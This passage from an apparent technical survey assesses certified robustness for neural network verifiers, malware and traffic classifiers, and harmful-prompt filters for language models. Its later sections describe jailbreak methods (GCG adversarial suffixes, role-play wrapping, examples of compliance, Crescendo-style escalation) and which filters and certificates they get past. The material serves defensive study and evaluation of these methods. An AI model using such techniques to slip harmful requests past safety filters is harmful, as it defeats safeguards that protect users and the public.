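The bigger obstacle is scale, and nobody could verify a modern image classifier this way. The average tool correctly solved 42% of the problems about individual layers but only 3% of those about small control networks, which have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 units. The 2024 version of one tool, ESBMC, solved 162 problems without an error. Manino and colleagues, who all help to develop ESBMC, found that the 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved only 114, again with no errors.

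### Does randomized smoothing escape?

Smoothing has an advantage here because its theorem holds for any function f. When the scheme counts votes over noisy copies of the input, f can be the deployed program itself, rounding errors included. The argument still works if the order of addition varies at random, as long as the probability of each label depends only on the noisy copy.

The votes still have to come from the deployed program. A company that certifies pictures on a server and classifies them on a phone uses two different functions. Even on one machine, certification may run the copies in large batches and prediction in small ones, and the experiments with altered networks showed that batch size alone can change the output.

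Rounding can also affect the noise, the sum of noise and picture, and the formula for the radius. Jin and colleagues ran the only direct test among these studies, attacking a smoothed classifier that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1. At the highest noise level, their attack succeeded on 21.11% of certified pictures when the vote used 100 copies and on 4.79% when it used 10,000. At the lowest level, the rates were 0.24% and 0.05%.

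Rounding probably did not cause most of these failures. The attack's success rate fell sharply when more copies were used, which reduces sampling error but has no obvious effect on rounding error. The attack also tried 1,000 variants of each altered picture and counted a success if any of them changed the vote, so there were many opportunities for a success to occur by chance. A changed vote doesn't have to contradict the certificate, which covers only the label that unlimited copies would produce. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to smoothing's error probability.

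They did not test the quality of the random numbers either. The proof assumes independent draws from an exact bell curve, while computers usually calculate pseudo-random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Small errors in the curve's shape are probably harmless. For example, one common method of turning 32-bit random integers into Gaussian noise cannot produce values beyond about 6.7σ. True Gaussian noise would exceed that limit less than once on average in the roughly 15 billion draws needed for 100,000 noisy copies of a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

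Predictable noise is a more serious concern, because an attacker who knows the seed can calculate the noise in advance and look for a change to the picture that wins that particular vote. The confidence calculation does not cover this attack, because it assumes that the noise is independent of the picture. A service can easily prevent the attack by choosing an unpredictable seed after the picture arrives. If the supplier of the network also wrote the sampling code, the buyer should inspect or replace that code, since it could be written to report false votes.

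### An honest supplier

Without an attacker, floating-point differences seldom change a verdict. Manino and colleagues translated some of the verification competition's networks into C and checked whether known counterexamples still worked. At least one did for all but 2 of 208 problems. This tests only the "unsafe" verdicts, but it suggests that ordinary networks behave much the same after translation.

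Bugs in the verifier deserve more attention, because they can produce completely false certificates for ordinary networks. The best protection is a verifier that writes out its proof in steps simple enough for a separate program to check. The user then has to trust the checker but not the much larger verifier. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing tools each work only with a specific verifier, which limits the user's options. The checker also needs to be simpler than the verifier. Manino and colleagues note that in software verification competitions, the programs that check proofs are themselves verifiers and can be wrong.

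A checker that uses exact arithmetic would also catch rounding errors in the proof, but not differences between the verified network and the one that ships. Suppose a supplier certifies a Lipschitz-bounded network in single precision, then ships it in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, to save memory. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart. Rounding two scores near 10 can therefore change a gap of 0.4 by up to about 0.06, or about 15%, and the certified radius changes with it. Rounding inside the network adds further error.

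The buyer should therefore repeat the accuracy tests and attacks on the finished build, with the same hardware, libraries and batch sizes as in service, and again after every update. These tests take little effort compared with verification, but they can only find failures, not prove that there are none. Certifying a slightly larger radius than the application needs is another easy precaution. Jia and Rinard, and Jin and colleagues, rightly reject such a margin as a guarantee, but it should absorb most small accidental errors.

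### A malicious supplier

A margin does not protect against an attacker who designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network that even CROWN wrongly verified, although its loose bounds had prevented such errors when the attacker could choose only the input. They also warn that if a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept untrusted networks, an attacker will design a network to pass.

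The simplest defence is to use weights from a trusted source, or to train the network in-house and pay for the data and computing time. A digital signature can confirm that nobody altered the file after the supplier signed it, but not that the supplier was honest. Checking for extreme weights would expose the networks in the experiment by Szász and colleagues, although a more careful attacker might hide such weights better.

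A buyer who must accept untrusted weights can fix the precision, rounding and order of every operation and make the verifier follow them exactly. Bound propagation is then sound for the deployed program. The program runs more slowly, because it can't use any fast routine or parallel addition that could change the order. Every new chip or library version may also require a new proof.

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the ordering problem. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, so sums work like whole-number addition and come out the same in any order unless they overflow. Jia and Rinard recommend a similar approach, with steps so coarse that rounding to the nearest one removes any error from the hardware. The verifier has to analyse this coarser network instead of the original, and researchers know less about training and verifying such networks.

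For a network from a trusted supplier, the certificates are good enough if the company uses a well-tested verifier and repeats its tests on the finished build. They are not a safe way to screen networks from strangers unless the proof covers the exact arithmetic the company will run.

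## Malware and network traffic classifiers

Malware writers have a strong incentive to keep altering a file until a detector passes it, so a robustness certificate for the detector would be useful. But attackers insert, delete and replace parts of files and network traffic, and the schemes designed for photographs don't certify robustness to those changes.

### Counting edits

A program file is a sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. The numbers are codes, so the size of the difference between two bytes means very little. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, for example, 116 can mean "jump if equal" and 117 "jump if not equal". Under the l2 norm, swapping one for the other is the smallest possible change, although it reverses a decision in the program.

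Insertions are a bigger problem because adding one byte at the start of a 250,000-byte file moves every other byte along by one place. If each byte typically differs from its neighbour by 50, the l2 length of the change is about 25,000, roughly 100 times that of the largest possible change to a single byte. This calculation has to ignore the extra byte at the end, because the l2 norm can only compare sequences of equal length. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) adds that an l2 certificate would cover impossible changes, such as adding 0.07 to a byte.

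They use edit distance instead, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one file into another. An inserted byte counts as one edit wherever it goes. A certificate with a radius of 100 covers every file an attacker can make from the original with 100 edits or fewer.

### Voting on what remains

RS-Del is a form of randomized smoothing that deletes bytes instead of adding the Gaussian noise used in the photograph scheme. It makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy independently with probability p, and joins the remaining bytes. A classifier trained on files shortened this way labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the final prediction. The deletion rate p is very high. At 99.5%, a 250,000-byte program shrinks to about 1,250 bytes.

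The proof is easiest to follow for substitutions. Suppose that an attacker replaces r bytes of a file, and that the scheme deletes the same positions from the original and the altered version. With probability p^r, all r replaced bytes are among those deleted. The two shortened copies are then identical, so they get the same label. In every other case, at least one replaced byte survives, and the proof assumes the worst, which is that the altered copy votes against the winning label. If that label had a share μ of the votes on the original, its share on the altered file is at least

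> μ − (1 − p^r).

This stays above one half as long as p^r is greater than 1.5 − μ. Solving for r gives the certified radius, rounded down to a whole number:

> r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p.

With a deletion rate of 0.995 and a vote share of 0.99, the radius is 134 edits.

Insertions and deletions do less damage per edit than substitutions, so Huang and colleagues can prove that the same formula holds for any mixture of the three. At the same settings, the radius would be 136 against an attacker who could only insert bytes and 780 against one who could only delete them. As with photographs, the scheme must estimate μ by sampling, so each certificate holds with high probability.

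Even if every copy gets the same label, the formula requires p^r to be at least one half, which limits the radius r to 138 at a deletion rate p of 99.5%. Sampling more copies hardly helps, because 1,000 unanimous copies already give a radius of 135 at an error probability of 0.001. Certification also takes little compute, because each copy is so short that 1,000 of them contain about as many bytes as five whole files.

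### Results on two collections of malware

Huang and colleagues applied RS-Del to MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes and labels it malicious or benign. They used two collections of Windows programs, Sleipnir2, from public sources, and VTFeed, from the file-scanning service VirusTotal. Without smoothing, MalConv labelled 98.9% of test files correctly in both collections. The last column of the table shows the ceiling calculated from the formula.

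| Dataset | Deletion rate | Ordinary accuracy | Median certified edits | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| Sleipnir2 | 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 68 |

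The median radius is within 1% of the ceiling in every row, so it depends almost entirely on the deletion rate. A buyer comparing two detectors would learn more from how much accuracy each one keeps at a given deletion rate than from their median radii.

At 99% deletion, accuracy falls by less than one point on Sleipnir2 but by 12 points on VTFeed. Huang and colleagues conclude that RS-Del can certify 128 bytes "without significant loss in detection accuracy", and their main result is a certified accuracy of 91% at that radius. Both statements hold only for Sleipnir2, because RS-Del can certify at most 68 edits at either deletion rate in the table for VTFeed.

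The gap probably arises because a classifier given one byte in 100 can't identify instructions. It has to rely on coarser features, such as how often each byte value occurs, and these may separate malware from ordinary programs much better in one collection than in the other.

Randomized ablation, the earlier scheme closest to RS-Del, blanks out bytes without closing the gaps and certifies robustness only to substitutions. On Sleipnir2, RS-Del had higher certified accuracy at every radius when both schemes removed the same share of bytes, even though RS-Del's certificates cover more kinds of change.

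RS-Del can also treat whole machine instructions as the units it deletes and counts. A certificate for 100 edits then covers 100 altered instructions, however many bytes each contains. A program called a disassembler works out where each instruction begins. A small change to the bytes can make the disassembler divide the code differently, so one edited byte may count as several edited instructions.

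### Unequal thresholds

Attackers want malware to pass as benign and seldom want the opposite. Huang and colleagues therefore let the developer lower the share of votes needed to call a file malicious. At 99.5% deletion on Sleipnir2, lowering this threshold raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes with no loss of accuracy. By the formula, a radius that large requires flagging a file when only about 5% of its copies are classified as malicious. A threshold this low can preserve accuracy only if the votes on most files are nearly unanimous.

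The lower threshold also helps with files that the detector calls benign. Someone might hide malicious code in a legitimate program by changing fewer than 137 bytes. If the original program is certified benign with a radius of 137, the certificate guarantees that the detector will miss the altered version. Assuming that the true label never changes within the radius could therefore cause harm here. With the threshold at 5%, a benign file needs 95% of the votes, and its certificate can cover at most 10 edits.

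The same problem is harmless for malicious files, because if 100 edits disable a piece of malware, few people would mind that the detector still flags it.

### Longer files and higher deletion rates

A fixed deletion rate suits some files better than others. At 99.5%, a program of 10,000 bytes keeps only about 50, while one of 10 million keeps 50,000, probably far more than the classifier needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, make the rate depend on length. For an input of n pieces, the rate is

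> 1 − k/n,

with a fixed minimum for short inputs. Each copy of a longer input then keeps about k pieces, whatever the length. If k is 50, the rate is 75% for a text of 200 words and 95% for one of 1,000. By the fixed-rate formula, the most that these rates can certify is 2 edits and 13 edits. A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts inputs into groups by length and searches for the best k in each group.

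The short proof no longer works, because an attacker who inserts something changes the length and therefore the deletion rate. AdaptDel instead calculates a worst-case vote for each possible combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, starting with no edits and adding more until some combination could change the label.

Huang and colleagues tested AdaptDel on text, using the language model RoBERTa as the classifier. The four tasks were rating Yelp reviews, judging film reviews, recognising unreliable news and filtering spam. The average certified radius was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods, while ordinary accuracy fell by no more than 2%. The gains were largest for long texts. Each text required 1,000 copies for the label and 4,000 more for the certificate.

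They also report that the median number of altered texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word pieces, this increase amounts to only around six extra edits at most, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by at least about 50,000.

Program files vary in length far more than reviews do, so adapting the deletion rate might help malware detectors even more, but the AdaptDel experiments did not include any. AdaptDel's certificate is valid within its radius, but padding beyond the radius could work better against AdaptDel than against RS-Del, because doubling a long file's length halves the number of its original bytes that survive in each copy. With RS-Del's fixed rate, padding doesn't change that number.

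### How much attackers change

The case for RS-Del's radius rests on a comparison with YARA, which security companies use to find malware by matching rules. Huang and colleagues ran a commercial set of YARA rules on a sample of VTFeed and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. Changing those bytes would defeat the rule, so an attacker can evade most rules with fewer edits than RS-Del can certify. This is a fair argument that 128 bytes is not trivial, but it doesn't show that an attacker facing a neural network would stop at 128.

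Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks on such networks without limiting the number of edits, and four produced files well outside the certified distance. The median certificate of 137 bytes covers about 0.06% of a file. An attacker who changes 1% of a 250,000-byte program makes 2,500 edits, which is 18 times as many as the median certificate allows and more than four times as many as the version with unequal thresholds allows.

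A higher deletion rate can't close this gap. If the vote is unanimous and the threshold is the usual one half, certifying edits to a share c of the file leaves about 0.69/c bytes in each copy, whatever the file's length. When c is 1%, that is 69 scattered bytes, which is probably too few for a detector to recognise malware. Lowering the threshold for "malicious" to 5% leaves about 300 bytes.

RS-Del helped against attacks that its certificates don't cover. Four of the six attacks succeeded less often against it than against plain MalConv, and the success rate of one attack with no previously known defence fell by 20 percentage points. But someone may design a better attack on the smoothed detector.

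When attackers mainly add material, an alternative is a monotone classifier, whose score for "malicious" never falls when the features it measures increase. If adding content can only increase those features, no amount of padding can make a detected file look benign. Huang and colleagues note that such detectors depend on suitable hand-designed features. The monotonicity constraint also limits what the detector can learn, but the guarantee holds for additions of any size, which are the easiest changes for an attacker to make.

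### Packets and timing

Network traffic classifiers label flows, which are sequences of packets sent between two machines. Much of this traffic is encrypted, so many classifiers rely on packet lengths and timing. An attacker can make packets longer, delay them or insert dummy packets.

Neither edit distance nor the l2 norm suits all of these changes. Padding each of 100 packets by one byte gives an edit distance of 100, because every packet changes, but an l2 norm of only 10. Inserting one dummy packet near the start gives an edit distance of 1, but it shifts every later packet by one position, so the l2 norm may be very large.

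Certifying a classifier against padding and dummy packets separately isn't enough to certify it against both together. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for combinations of discrete and continuous changes. Suppose a label has 90% of the votes, and that permitted padding and permitted dummy packets could each remove 35 points. The label would keep a majority of 55% under either change alone, but both together could leave it with 20%.

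*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore certifies classifiers against padding, delays and dummy packets together. It is also a smoothing scheme, and its random copies include the kinds of change the attacker can make. Yan and colleagues tested it on two public traffic datasets with six classifiers, kFP, Kitsune, Whisper, DFNet, YaTC and TrafficFormer. These range from traditional machine learning on summary statistics to transformers, and some read the raw bytes. Yan and colleagues report that CertTA gives much stronger guarantees against three types of attack than three earlier schemes, including RS-Del, with "very minimal performance reductions on clean traffic".

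Delattre and colleagues call CertTA's certification method "ad hoc". Their own theorem gives an exact worst case for one combination, Gaussian noise on the continuous part of the input with any independent random changes to the discrete part. Their criticism is about generality and doesn't show that CertTA's certificates are wrong. CertTA is probably the better starting point for protecting a network because it is built around what attackers do to packets.

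Delay matters more for network traffic classifiers than for malware scanners. A mail server can hold an attachment for a few seconds, but a firewall that blocks harmful connections has to decide while packets are still arriving. Smoothing has to classify many altered copies of each input, which is easier to accommodate when the classifier only raises alerts for people to examine later.

Intrusion detection also provides a rare example of researchers comparing their certificate with the attacker's budget. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) sensibly limits its l2 certificate to the traffic features that an attacker can control. Its threat model allows each of these features to change by up to 0.05, so the largest possible total change has an l2 norm between 0.19 and 0.26, depending on the number of features. The certified radii are 0.05 and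 0.15, so, as the paper acknowledges, they do not cover the whole budget.

### Does a partial guarantee raise the attacker's cost?

A defender might argue that a certificate can be useful without stopping every attack, because it forces attackers to make larger changes. Huang and colleagues make a similar argument for RS-Del. Many attacks on malware detectors make small changes one at a time, so the number of edits grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and an attacker would prefer to make fewer edits.

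How much a certificate hinders an attacker depends on how much effort larger edits take. Once an attacker has automated the process, changing 500 bytes instead of 50 may take only a little more computing time, and the finished malware works just as well. A certificate for 137 bytes makes such an attack only slightly harder. It would help more if something else limited the size of the file or the number of places the attacker could change.

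The argument is stronger for network traffic, where large changes hinder the attack while it runs. Padding and dummy packets use bandwidth, and delays slow the attack down. Large changes may also look unusual. Yan and colleagues combined CertTA with an anomaly detector, a model that flags traffic unlike what it normally receives. Small changes are then likely to fall within the certificate, and large ones are likely to be flagged. They report a consistently high rate of successful defence at different strengths of attack.

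Combining a robustness certificate with an anomaly detector is promising, but only the certified part is proven. An attacker can look for changes just large enough to fall outside the certified range but ordinary enough for the detector to miss. The operator can make this harder by setting the detector to flag smaller changes, but it will then raise more false alarms on legitimate traffic.

RS-Del certifies malware classifiers against the right kinds of change, but against far fewer changes than known attacks make, so a company should not rely on its certificates to keep malware out. CertTA is better suited to the attacks that traffic classifiers face, because it covers the changes attackers make to packets, and attackers have a reason to keep those changes small.

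## Filters for harmful prompts to language models

Companies that run chatbots often put a filter in front of the language model to catch requests for dangerous help. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that an attacker can get such a request past a model's safety training by adding a string of seemingly random words. Their program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for strings that work. Strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) succeeded up to 84% of the time, even on models whose internals the researchers could not see.

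The certificate only needs to cover harmful prompts. If the filter recognises a harmful request, it must still flag the request after an attacker adds or changes a limited number of tokens. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proves this for added tokens, using a procedure called erase-and-check. The paper does not certify harmless prompts, because few users would try to get their own harmless prompts rejected.

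### Erase-and-check

Suppose the attacker can add up to d tokens at the end of a request. The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, erases the last token and runs the filter again, and continues until it has erased d tokens. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

The proof takes two sentences. If the attacker adds an ending α of at most d tokens to a harmful request P, then one of the shortened versions is exactly P. So if the filter flags P, the procedure flags P + α, whatever α contains. Averaging over a collection of harmful requests gives

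> detection rate of erase-and-check under attack ≥ detection rate of the filter on the original requests.

The same inequality holds for a filter that answers partly at random, with each request's probability of detection replacing the yes-or-no answer. A developer can therefore find the certified detection rate by running the plain filter on unaltered harmful requests.

Kumar and colleagues tested their filters on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had published with their GCG attack. Llama 2, a general language model instructed to judge prompts, detected 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, detected all of its 120 test requests. Without the erasing step, a version of GCG aimed at the DistilBERT filter cut its detection rate to zero with 12 added tokens.

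The proof treats a prompt as a list of tokens, but users send text. If the attacker's text follows the last word of the request without a space, the tokenizer may split the text differently, and possibly none of the shortened prompts will end exactly where the request did. A careful developer would also erase single characters near the cut, which requires more checks.

### How many checks

An attacker can also put the extra tokens elsewhere in the prompt. The procedure then has to erase each block of up to d tokens in turn to cover one block inserted anywhere, or each set of up to d tokens to cover scattered ones. The table gives the number of checks for a prompt of n = 60 tokens, including those the attacker added.

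| What the attacker adds | Number of checks | For n = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| An ending of up to 20 tokens | d + 1 | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | nd − d(d − 1)/2 + 1 | 1,011 |
| Up to 3 scattered tokens | all sets of up to 3 tokens | 36,051 |
| Up to 6 scattered tokens | all sets of up to 6 tokens | about 56 million |

Using DistilBERT on one A100 graphics card, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds to check a prompt for inserted blocks of up to 30 tokens. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. They knew of no existing attack that scatters its tokens, so the checks for inserted blocks cover the attacks that prompted the work.

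Checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions took less than 0.03 seconds and caught more than 90% of GCG's attacks. The sample includes the original request only about 30% of the time, so the filter must often be recognising requests with part of the attacker's ending still attached. Sampling is useful in practice, but it loses the guarantee that comes from checking every version.

### False alarms

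Every extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless texts, and its errors on different versions of a prompt are independent. With the 21 checks needed for added endings, the chance that a harmless prompt passes them all is 0.995^21, or 0.90, so the procedure flags about 10% of harmless prompts. With the 1,011 checks needed for inserted blocks, it would flag 99.4% of them. To keep false alarms at 1%, the filter's error rate per check would have to be below 0.05% for added endings and about 0.001% for inserted blocks.

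Real errors are far from independent, because neighbouring versions of a prompt share most of their words. The DistilBERT version of the filter passed 118 of 120 harmless prompts (98.3%) for inserted blocks of up to 10, 20 and 30 tokens. Kumar and colleagues had included shortened harmless prompts in its training. They did not train Llama 2 this way, and they stopped at blocks of 12 tokens because it had become too inaccurate and slow.

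Two errors in 120 prompts give only a rough estimate of the error rate, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 6%. At the measured rate, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly refuse about 17,000 of them. Its users' prompts may also be harder to judge than the test prompts, which ChatGPT wrote.

The guarantee itself causes some false alarms. "How do I build a bomb shelter" is "How do I build a bomb" with one word added. A procedure that guarantees the shorter request will be flagged even with words added to the end must also flag the longer one. Better training cannot prevent this unless the filter stops recognising the shorter request as harmful.

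### Changed tokens

Erase-and-check does not cover an attacker who replaces words in the request. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use randomized smoothing to certify filters against such replacements. They make many noisy copies of a prompt, either masking each token with probability β or replacing it with a random other token. A language model then tries to reconstruct each copy and judges whether it is harmful.

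For masking, the bound has the same form as the one for deleting bytes from files. If the filter flags a share p of the noisy copies and the attacker then changes d tokens, the share that it flags is still at least

> p − (1 − β^d).

For the same p, random replacement gives a bound at least as good, but the difference is small when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

With β at 10%, this bound guarantees a share of only 10% after one changed token, 1% after two and 0.01% after four, even if the filter flags every noisy copy of the original. A majority vote therefore could not certify a single change, so Chen and colleagues flag a prompt if the share is at least 0.0046%, or 46 copies in a million. They tested this on 50 AdvBench requests, using a million noisy copies of each. The table shows the average certified radius for each model they used as the filter.

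| Type of noise | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Estimated limit set by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (tokens) | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Random replacement (tokens) | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| SmoothLLM (characters) | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

The low threshold makes these radii possible. In a smaller comparison, raising it to 10% or 50% reduced the average radius for both token methods to zero. But with the low threshold, passing a prompt as harmless takes about 100,000 runs of a language model, because even with that many noisy copies, there is a 1% chance that the filter flags none of them when an attacked prompt is right at the threshold. The low threshold also brings back the false-alarm problem, because a harmless prompt avoids a false alarm only if the filter flags fewer than 46 of every million noisy copies. Chen and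 colleagues set the threshold using harmless prompts from another benchmark, MTBench, and warn that this is not an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

The last column of the table gives the researchers' estimate of how robust any correct filter could be. For each request, they judged the smallest number of tokens that carry its harmful meaning and subtracted one. Beyond that number of changes, an attacker can make the request harmless, and a filter that still flags it is wrong. The researchers' own annotations may be generous. Changing "bomb" to "kite" takes one replacement, so the limit for the earlier example is zero. Still, the estimate shows that short requests leave little room for larger certificates. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the limit rose to 14.60 tokens, while random replacement with β at 25% certified only 6.62.

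They also report an average radius of 6.41 for Llama-3-8B in a "suffix-attack" setting. They keep the first ten tokens of the request fixed, add 20 copies of a padding string, and apply noise to everything after the fixed part. The 6.41 counts replacements within that noisy region. These certificates do not cover insertions or deletions, so the figure does not mean that a harmful prompt will still be caught after an attacker adds six tokens, and it cannot be compared with the 20 added tokens in erase-and-check.

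### Under strong attack

Chen and colleagues also built a stronger version of GCG to test defended chatbots. One defence rejects prompts that look statistically unlikely, as GCG's strings usually do. The defended chatbot refused 98% of the requests when the attack searched for strings using the undefended Vicuna model, but none when it searched using the whole defended system. Across four non-random defences and three models, the refusal rate was zero in 11 of the 12 combinations and 2% in the other.

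Chatbots with masking or random replacement still refused 80% to 88% of the requests under the same attack. Chen and colleagues sensibly do not treat this as real robustness. Randomness makes it hard to see which changes help the attack, so the search may miss strings that would work. An attacker with 20 tokens can also make a harmful request look harmless, for example by adding an instruction to refuse and explain the danger. The refusal rates are therefore only upper limits on robustness, and probably loose ones.

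### Guarantees that rest on assumptions

The SmoothLLM row in the table refers to a defence that Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023. It makes several copies of a prompt with random character changes, has the chatbot answer each one, and follows the majority. Its original guarantee was weaker than the certificates above. As Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, it relies on a parameter k for how sensitive an attack is to such changes; in effect, it assumes that the attack fails once k characters have changed. This is plausible for GCG's fragile strings, but less so for a request in ordinary language, which still makes sense with a few typing errors.

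Lin and colleagues rewrite the altered copies of a prompt into normal text before the chatbot answers them. Their guarantee also depends on an assumption. With 10 copies, their theorem guarantees a 95% chance of refusal if the chatbot refuses each copy with a probability of at least 89%. With 100 copies, 62% is enough. Voting makes a usually correct answer more reliable, but the theorem does not prove that the chatbot will usually refuse the next attacker's prompt.

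In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) replace random words with synonyms instead of masking them. They first have a language model pick out the most important words of a prompt. After the substitutions, they group the resulting texts by meaning and count votes only in the largest group. They report larger certified radii with less computation than earlier certified methods.

The radius applies to the shortened prompt, though, and an attacker edits the full one. A single edit there could change which words the language model keeps. The formula is a bigger concern. It certifies a number of changed words if the winning label's lead in the vote is greater than

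> 2γΔ,

where Δ is the chance that at least one changed word escapes substitution, and γ, between 0 and 1, stands for how stable the meaning is. If γ is below one half, a unanimous vote passes this test for any number of changes, even if the attacker replaces every word. No useful filter is that robust, so the certificate is only as trustworthy as the value of γ.

### Rewording, role play and longer conversations

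People who misuse chatbots can reword a request that the filter would recognise, put it in a story or spread it over several messages. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists paraphrase attacks among the most frequent threats in production. Rewording changes most of the tokens, so the new version normally lies outside every certified set around the original.

Erase-and-check protects a reworded harmful prompt against added tokens only if the filter recognises the new wording. The 92% for Llama 2 is an average over a fixed list of prompts, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings until the filter misses one.

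The same dependence appears when a model judges a chatbot's answers instead of its prompts. Seferis and colleagues certify that a model's answer to an altered picture stays harmless, and allow for a judge that makes mistakes. They show that the usual certificate remains valid if the judge is wrong less than half the time, but they assume it is equally likely to misjudge harmful and harmless answers. If the judge instead misses 40% of harmful answers, never flags a harmless one, and calls 90% of all answers harmless, only 83% are harmless.

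A role-play prompt may contain the harmful request word for word, with a story before and after it. Erasing the end of the prompt leaves the story in front, so the procedure would have to check every continuous excerpt to find the request, or 24,310 excerpts for a prompt of 220 tokens. Checking every excerpt would also flag a news article that quotes the request, or a moderator's question about whether the request breaks the rules.

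Noise can make a chatbot easier to misuse. In one attack that Chen and colleagues tested, the prompt includes five examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests. Vicuna refused 66% of these prompts without a defence, but only 30% with masking and 16% with random replacement. The certificates cover only small edits to a prompt, so they don't apply to this attack.

Attacks spread over several messages are among the most effective. In Crescendo, the attacker starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) cites near-perfect success for Crescendo in fewer than ten turns, and success rates above 70% for human testers against deployed defences. A filter that checks each message separately may miss such an attack because no single message need be harmful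 on its own.

Liu and colleagues try to extend certificates to whole conversations. If each turn is safe with probability at least 95% whatever has happened before, ten turns are all safe with probability at least 0.95^10, or about 60%. For GPT-4o, multiplying this way gives a lower bound of 44% for five turns and 20% for ten. Their method raises these bounds to 55% and 32%.

Part of that method, as defined, cannot improve the bound. It uses the lowest probability, over all safe states of the conversation, that the next turn is safe and also preserves most of the conversation's distance from unsafe states. This can't be higher than the lowest probability that the next turn is merely safe, so raising it to the tenth power can't give a better bound. The estimates for Llama 2 are 79% for the stricter condition and 78% for safety alone. The true values can't be in that order, so the discrepancy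 probably reflects sampling error or different estimation methods.

The formal guarantee also covers only small edits to each message, up to five characters in the main experiments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not extend to Crescendo. GPT-4o stayed safe in 62% of their ten-turn Crescendo-style tests, above the 32% bound, but their version of the attack was probably weaker than the original, given Crescendo's published success rates. Even a valid 32% bound would offer little protection, because an attacker can start a new conversation after each failure.

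### Certificates for agents

Other work from 2026 still certifies text against small edits. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, mask random tokens only in the part of a prompt that an attacker can change, and train the model to handle the masked text. On Llama 3, they report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% under character-level noise. This makes smoothing much more practical, but the guarantee is still measured in changed tokens.

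Researchers have begun to certify the actions of agents, which are language models that can use software tools. *CAGE* (2026) concerns which tool calls an agent may make when tools return uncertain data. It cites ToolCert, a 2025 method that gives a lower bound on how often an agent picks the right tool when an attacker writes some of the tool descriptions.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (October 2026) relies least on the wording of prompts. It places a filter between the model and its tools, and uses logs of past actions to keep the probability of an unsafe outcome within a bounded task below a chosen ceiling. The certificate holds for any model restricted to the actions the filter allows, so rewording a request does not help an attacker. The researchers tested one filter with a scripted agent and three open-weight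 language models. The scheme is better suited to misuse that ends in an action, such as deleting files or sending money. It does not help when the harm lies in the text of an answer, and it presumably requires logs that reflect how the tools will behave in future.

No company appears to have said publicly that it runs a certified prompt filter or a certified agent, but this is only weak evidence that none does, because companies disclose little about their filters. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues that companies are deploying agents in safety-critical settings before the theory needed to certify them exists.

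A chatbot company worried about automatically generated text added to the end of harmful prompts could reasonably use erase-and-check with a small trained filter, after measuring false alarms on its own users' prompts. It should not rely on any of these text certificates against people who write their own prompts, because the certified changes are too small to include rewording, role play or gradual escalation.

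## Accepting or rejecting inputs by their certificates

A bank lets customers pay in cheques by photographing them, and a neural network reads each digit of the amount. A dishonest customer could alter the file so that the network reads a 1 as a 7. To prevent this, the bank tries to certify every digit as it arrives. If the certificate reaches a chosen radius, the system uses the network's answer. Otherwise, a clerk reads the cheque. The certifier then works as a gate, which Mangal and colleagues write as

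> F⊥(x) = F(x) if the certifier proves that F is r-locally robust at x; otherwise F⊥(x) = ⊥,

where r is the gate's radius and ⊥ stands for abstaining.

Mangal and colleagues prove that this gate defeats every attacker whose changes stay within r. Cullen and colleagues prove that a certificate gives no information about whether anyone has attacked the input. Both theorems are correct, but they make different assumptions about the attacker.

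### The two theorems

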